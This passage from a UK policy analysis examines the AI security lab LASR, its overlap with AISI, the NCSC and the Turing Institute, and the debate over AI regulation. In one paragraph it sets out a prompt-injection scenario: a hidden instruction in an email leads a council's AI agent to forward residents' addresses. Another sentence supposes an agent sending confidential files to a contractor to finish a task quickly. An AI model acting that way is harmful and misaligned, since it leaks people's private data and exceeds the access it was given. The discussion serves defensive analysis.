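The two cyber projects together will receive £130 million, more than eight times LASR's announced total. Stan (2026) noted in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that the Treasury did not say when the tools would come into use or how far they would act without human oversight. The projects have to protect real systems across the economy, so they would cost more than a research programme in any case. Their budgets show how much more the government was prepared to spend on AI security by late 2026, but they do not prove that LASR had too little.

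The new biosecurity laboratory also shows that ministers can put a figure on companies' support when they want to. The Treasury valued the AI model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide at up to £200 million, whereas the announcements about Cisco's work with LASR gave no value. The National Cyber Shield includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security innovators, which is more than all the public money announced for LASR. Companies like the six in LASR Validate could presumably apply to the fund.

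## Overlap with the AI Security Institute and fit with the AI Opportunities Action Plan

Nobody seems to have argued at length that LASR duplicated existing work. *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* came closest, with a passing reference to it as "another lab". Suspecting duplication would have been reasonable, because AISI, the NCSC and the Alan Turing Institute all worked on AI and security before McFadden launched LASR.

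### Who runs LASR

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) received a written question, dated 3 December 2024, about which department would be responsible for LASR. This was unclear from the launch because McFadden spoke for the Cabinet Office but DSIT ran AI policy. Doughty replied that departments had developed the idea jointly and that LASR was "an FCDO-led ISF programme". McFadden was the lab's public sponsor, although his department did not lead the programme. The foreign secretary is also responsible for GCHQ, which may explain why the FCDO led it.

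A second question that day was how LASR would complement existing cyber defence organisations. Doughty said it would "complement or enhance" them and offer new ways of working "where appropriate". He did not name any organisations or give examples.

Later that month, a peer asked in the House of Lords what LASR could offer the public and private sectors. The science minister, Lord Vallance, replied mostly about AISI, saying it was working with LASR and the NCSC to understand how cyber security and AI security interact, "coordinating where there are shared objectives". That amounts to admitting some overlap, but he did not say which body would lead if two of them wanted to study the same problem.

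DSIT's own work also overlapped with LASR's. Three weeks earlier, Vallance (2024) had told the Lords in *Artificial Intelligence* that the department was addressing cyber security risks "to and from AI", which is almost exactly how LASR describes its mission. DSIT had already published a risk assessment and a voluntary code of practice.

All three questions about LASR were requests for information and none expressed a view of the lab, so they are not evidence of opposition to it.

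### Where the remits meet

| Body | Who runs it | Main question | Methods | What it publishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LASR | The Foreign Office led it at the start | How can attackers exploit AI systems or use AI against the UK, and what would stop them? | Funds university research and supports companies that develop security products | Research themes and company programmes; most of the research is secret |
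| AISI | DSIT until July 2026, then the Cabinet Office | What serious risks do advanced AI models pose, and what reduces them? | Tests models, often before release, and studies safeguards | Test results, research papers and evaluation software |
| NCSC | GCHQ | How can the UK resist cyberattacks, whether or not they use AI? | Assesses threats, advises organisations and helps them respond | Threat assessments, guidance and an annual review |
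| Alan Turing Institute | Itself, as an independent organisation | How can the UK advance data science and AI? | Research and training | Academic research |

The Turing Institute has been moving closer to the other three. Clark (2025), then a junior technology minister, told Parliament in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* that the technology secretary had proposed shifting the Turing Institute's remit towards national security and defence. Clark called its work and AISI's "complementary".

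The AI Security Institute (AISI) also does work that would fit LASR's remit. It compared the hacking abilities of open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones. Two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap measures how quickly a threat from AI spreads, and LASR's mission covers such threats.

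An example shows how the four bodies might divide the work. Suppose a council lets an AI agent read residents' housing files so it can answer their emails. An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward him other residents' addresses. The agent's model receives the council's instructions and the email as one stretch of text, so it may obey the attacker.

AISI could run this attack many times against several companies' models to measure how often it succeeds against each. LASR's researchers might concentrate on the system around the model, for example by letting the agent open only the file of the resident who wrote in. LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* lists AI agents and access controls among its subjects. A start-up in one of LASR's programmes might sell the council a tool that checks the agent's outgoing messages. The NCSC would warn other councils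 and advise them, and the Turing Institute could do some of the research, for LASR or independently.

AISI and LASR overlap most in studying the model itself, since both have reason to ask why it obeys an attacker and whether more training would help. If an AI agent sends confidential files to an outside contractor because that is the quickest way to finish a task, the model has caused harm without an attacker, which concerns AISI much more than LASR. If a thief gets the files through a badly configured server, LASR and the NCSC have reason to investigate, but testing the model would reveal nothing.

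AISI, the NCSC and the Turing Institute are also partners in LASR, so some overlap may be deliberate. Two groups can usefully study the same weakness if they share results, but it is hard to tell from outside whether they do. The ministers did not set out a division of labour in their answers.

### The renaming of AISI

The overlap grew when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed AISI in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

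AISI continued to work on AI safety. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that future risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He also told the institute to test both open and closed models, wherever they came from.

Most of the criticism was about the government's statement that AISI would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, said this risked leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. He could not tell whether the government still had a plan for them. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

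Kyle replied that the institute's work "won't change". He told UK Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with Rishi Sunak's promise as prime minister in 2023, recalled by The Independent, that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Kyle may have been right about the staff's daily work, but the official scope had narrowed. His letter partly answered Birtwistle's question by naming other DSIT programmes on bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems.

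Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, objected on different grounds (Khlaaf, 2025). She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the risks of using advanced AI in defence, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would approve systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships. The press release that announced AISI's new name also announced an agreement to explore how Anthropic's AI assistant could help public services, while AISI continued to evaluate the company's models. This gave her concern a concrete basis, though it does not show that AISI evaluated the company's models leniently.

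Khlaaf's argument about AISI also has some bearing on LASR. She warned that advanced models have cyber vulnerabilities and that adversaries can extract sensitive data used to train them. LASR studies problems of this sort in partnership with industry. Its conflict of interest is smaller because it does research and does not approve models for use. None of the three critics was judging McFadden, since Kyle had made the decision.

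### AISI's standing in late 2026

By autumn 2026, the main complaint about AISI was that it lacked power. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) called the institute "highly effective" and credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. But it cannot legally compel a company to hand over a model. In September the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and the institute was without access for 17 days. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" while demands for regulation grew.

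The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It called AISI's work "invaluable" but noted that AISI "is not a regulator". It identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including no legal right to examine models, no duty on companies to report incidents and no power to stop a release. Seven of the committee's eleven members were Labour, so the criticism did not come only from the opposition. The gaps concern legal powers over AI developers, which LASR could not supply however good its research was.

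Cavanaugh and Camilleri advised AISI against becoming a research funder, which would reduce its overlap with LASR by leaving more of that role to programmes like LASR. They also suggested that AISI consider research on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. This would increase the overlap, because LASR's 2025 programme for small firms had already covered agent security.

On 29 November, AISI's own directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote a warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace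 human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The letter supports Kyle's assurance that AISI would keep working on risks from the models themselves. In it, the directors raised the risk of losing control of AI, a central concern of AI safety, nearly two years after "safety" was removed from the institute's name. The letter is also some evidence against Khlaaf's fear of superficial approval, at least at the top of the organisation, but it doesn't address the complaint about bias.

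At the same hearing, Burnham said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase could come from victims getting better at recognising AI's involvement, but it matches the trend McFadden had forecast. The Straits Times also reported Burnham as saying there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack that forced services offline at McFadden's current department, Work and Pensions.

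### How LASR fits the Action Plan

LASR was already running when the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, so McFadden did not present it in November as a way to carry out that growth plan. But growth was part of the case for the lab from the start. At the launch, Markson reported, Doughty said the lab would counter adversaries who wanted to use AI to undermine Britain's "national security and economic prosperity".

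Ministers later linked AI security to the plan through trust. The plan depends on businesses and public services adopting AI, which they may not do if they think the systems are unsafe, so the government has to reduce the risks to get the growth. Kyle (2025), in *The Government response to the Call for Views on the cyber security*, said that taking full advantage of AI required building trust in it. In his February statement on AISI, he said that none of the Action Plan's aims was possible "unless we can mitigate the risks".

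In May 2025, McFadden made a different economic argument, that the cyber security industry itself creates jobs and revenue. This is compatible with Kyle's argument, but researchers can test it by counting firms, workers and sales. Kyle's argument depends on whether better security leads organisations to adopt AI they would otherwise have avoided, which is much harder to measure.

LASR aims to bring AI security research to market, which could help the industry McFadden was promoting, and to improve the practices of organisations that use AI. These aims could sometimes conflict, because a lab that wants companies to adopt AI has a reason to play down flaws that might put them off. Secrecy would make this hard to detect, though there is no sign that LASR has done it.

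The related business of AI assurance, which checks whether AI systems work as they should, offers some support for McFadden's view. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the British sector at 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. They also cite a government calculation that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right policies. That would be a roughly twentyfold increase, so the forecast deserves caution. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also thought Britain could become a leading exporter of assurance, but said AI would not spread through the economy unless people trusted it.

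### Growth, safeguards and the missing AI bill

Some critics of the wider policy accepted the government's reasoning about trust but thought ministers had not acted on it. Birtwistle warned in 2025 that inaction on bias could turn public opinion against AI. If he was right, narrowing AISI's scope could reduce the AI adoption that the Action Plan relies on.

In a House of Commons exchange on 20 May 2026, published by Westminster Brief, one MP asked whether it was still enough to rely on companies' voluntary commitments through AISI, given warnings that advanced AI could pose existential risks. Narayan, then a junior technology minister, answered that existing regulations covered AI where people used it. He also cited new powers to apply rules on illegal content to chatbots.

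Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, said that AISI's testing before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether the voluntary approach to testing needed a review. Narayan replied that a number of those images were illegal and that the government would enforce the law, which dealt only with punishment after the fact. On the voluntary approach, he said only that the government was having "ongoing conversations on further policy".

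The Liberal Democrat spokesperson then said that ministers lacked a "coherent, joined-up strategy" and asked what had happened to the government's AI bill. She also worried about growth and feared that Britain would waste an early lead. Narayan replied that the Action Plan was the strategy and that the government had delivered 75% of it. This is a fair answer to the charge that no strategy existed, but the figure measures progress on the government's own list of tasks, and he did not say whether or when a bill would appear.

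The government's tone had changed by October. Narayan, who now attended cabinet, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when laws protecting child workers achieved little until the state created factory inspectors in 1833. The comparison is awkward for AISI because the inspectors had laws to enforce, and the committee found a month later that the UK still had no legislative framework for the most advanced AI.

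At the November hearing, Burnham proposed four principles as a starting point for an international agreement:

- humans should keep control of AI and be able to intervene when it goes wrong
- developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts should check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies
- AI should bring the greatest possible benefit while governments limit the dangers

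Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said the principles echoed its report. The principles are a response to the demand for safeguards but do not yet bind any company.

Dodds, the Liberal Democrats and the committee were all criticising the government's general AI policy, not McFadden's lab.

### The near silence about LASR

The AI policy community has discussed AISI at length but has said very little about LASR. In an Effective Altruism Forum post that mostly reproduced the government's announcement, Marsh remarked that LASR's founding had "largely flown under the radar". This is only one person's impression, but one would expect members of that forum to debate a new government AI lab.

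One likely reason is that many people in this community care most about what the leading AI companies build and whether governments can restrain them. AISI tests those companies' models and an AI bill could impose duties on them, but LASR does neither. Another reason may be that the lab has recruited many of the people best qualified to judge it, since its partners include several of the country's main centres of AI and cyber security research.

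That also makes the available praise hard to rely on. In the University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research*, Sadie Creese called LASR "a crucial initiative" at a time when it was increasingly important to understand how AI and cyber security interact. Creese is an expert in the subject, but she directs Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, which does research for the lab.
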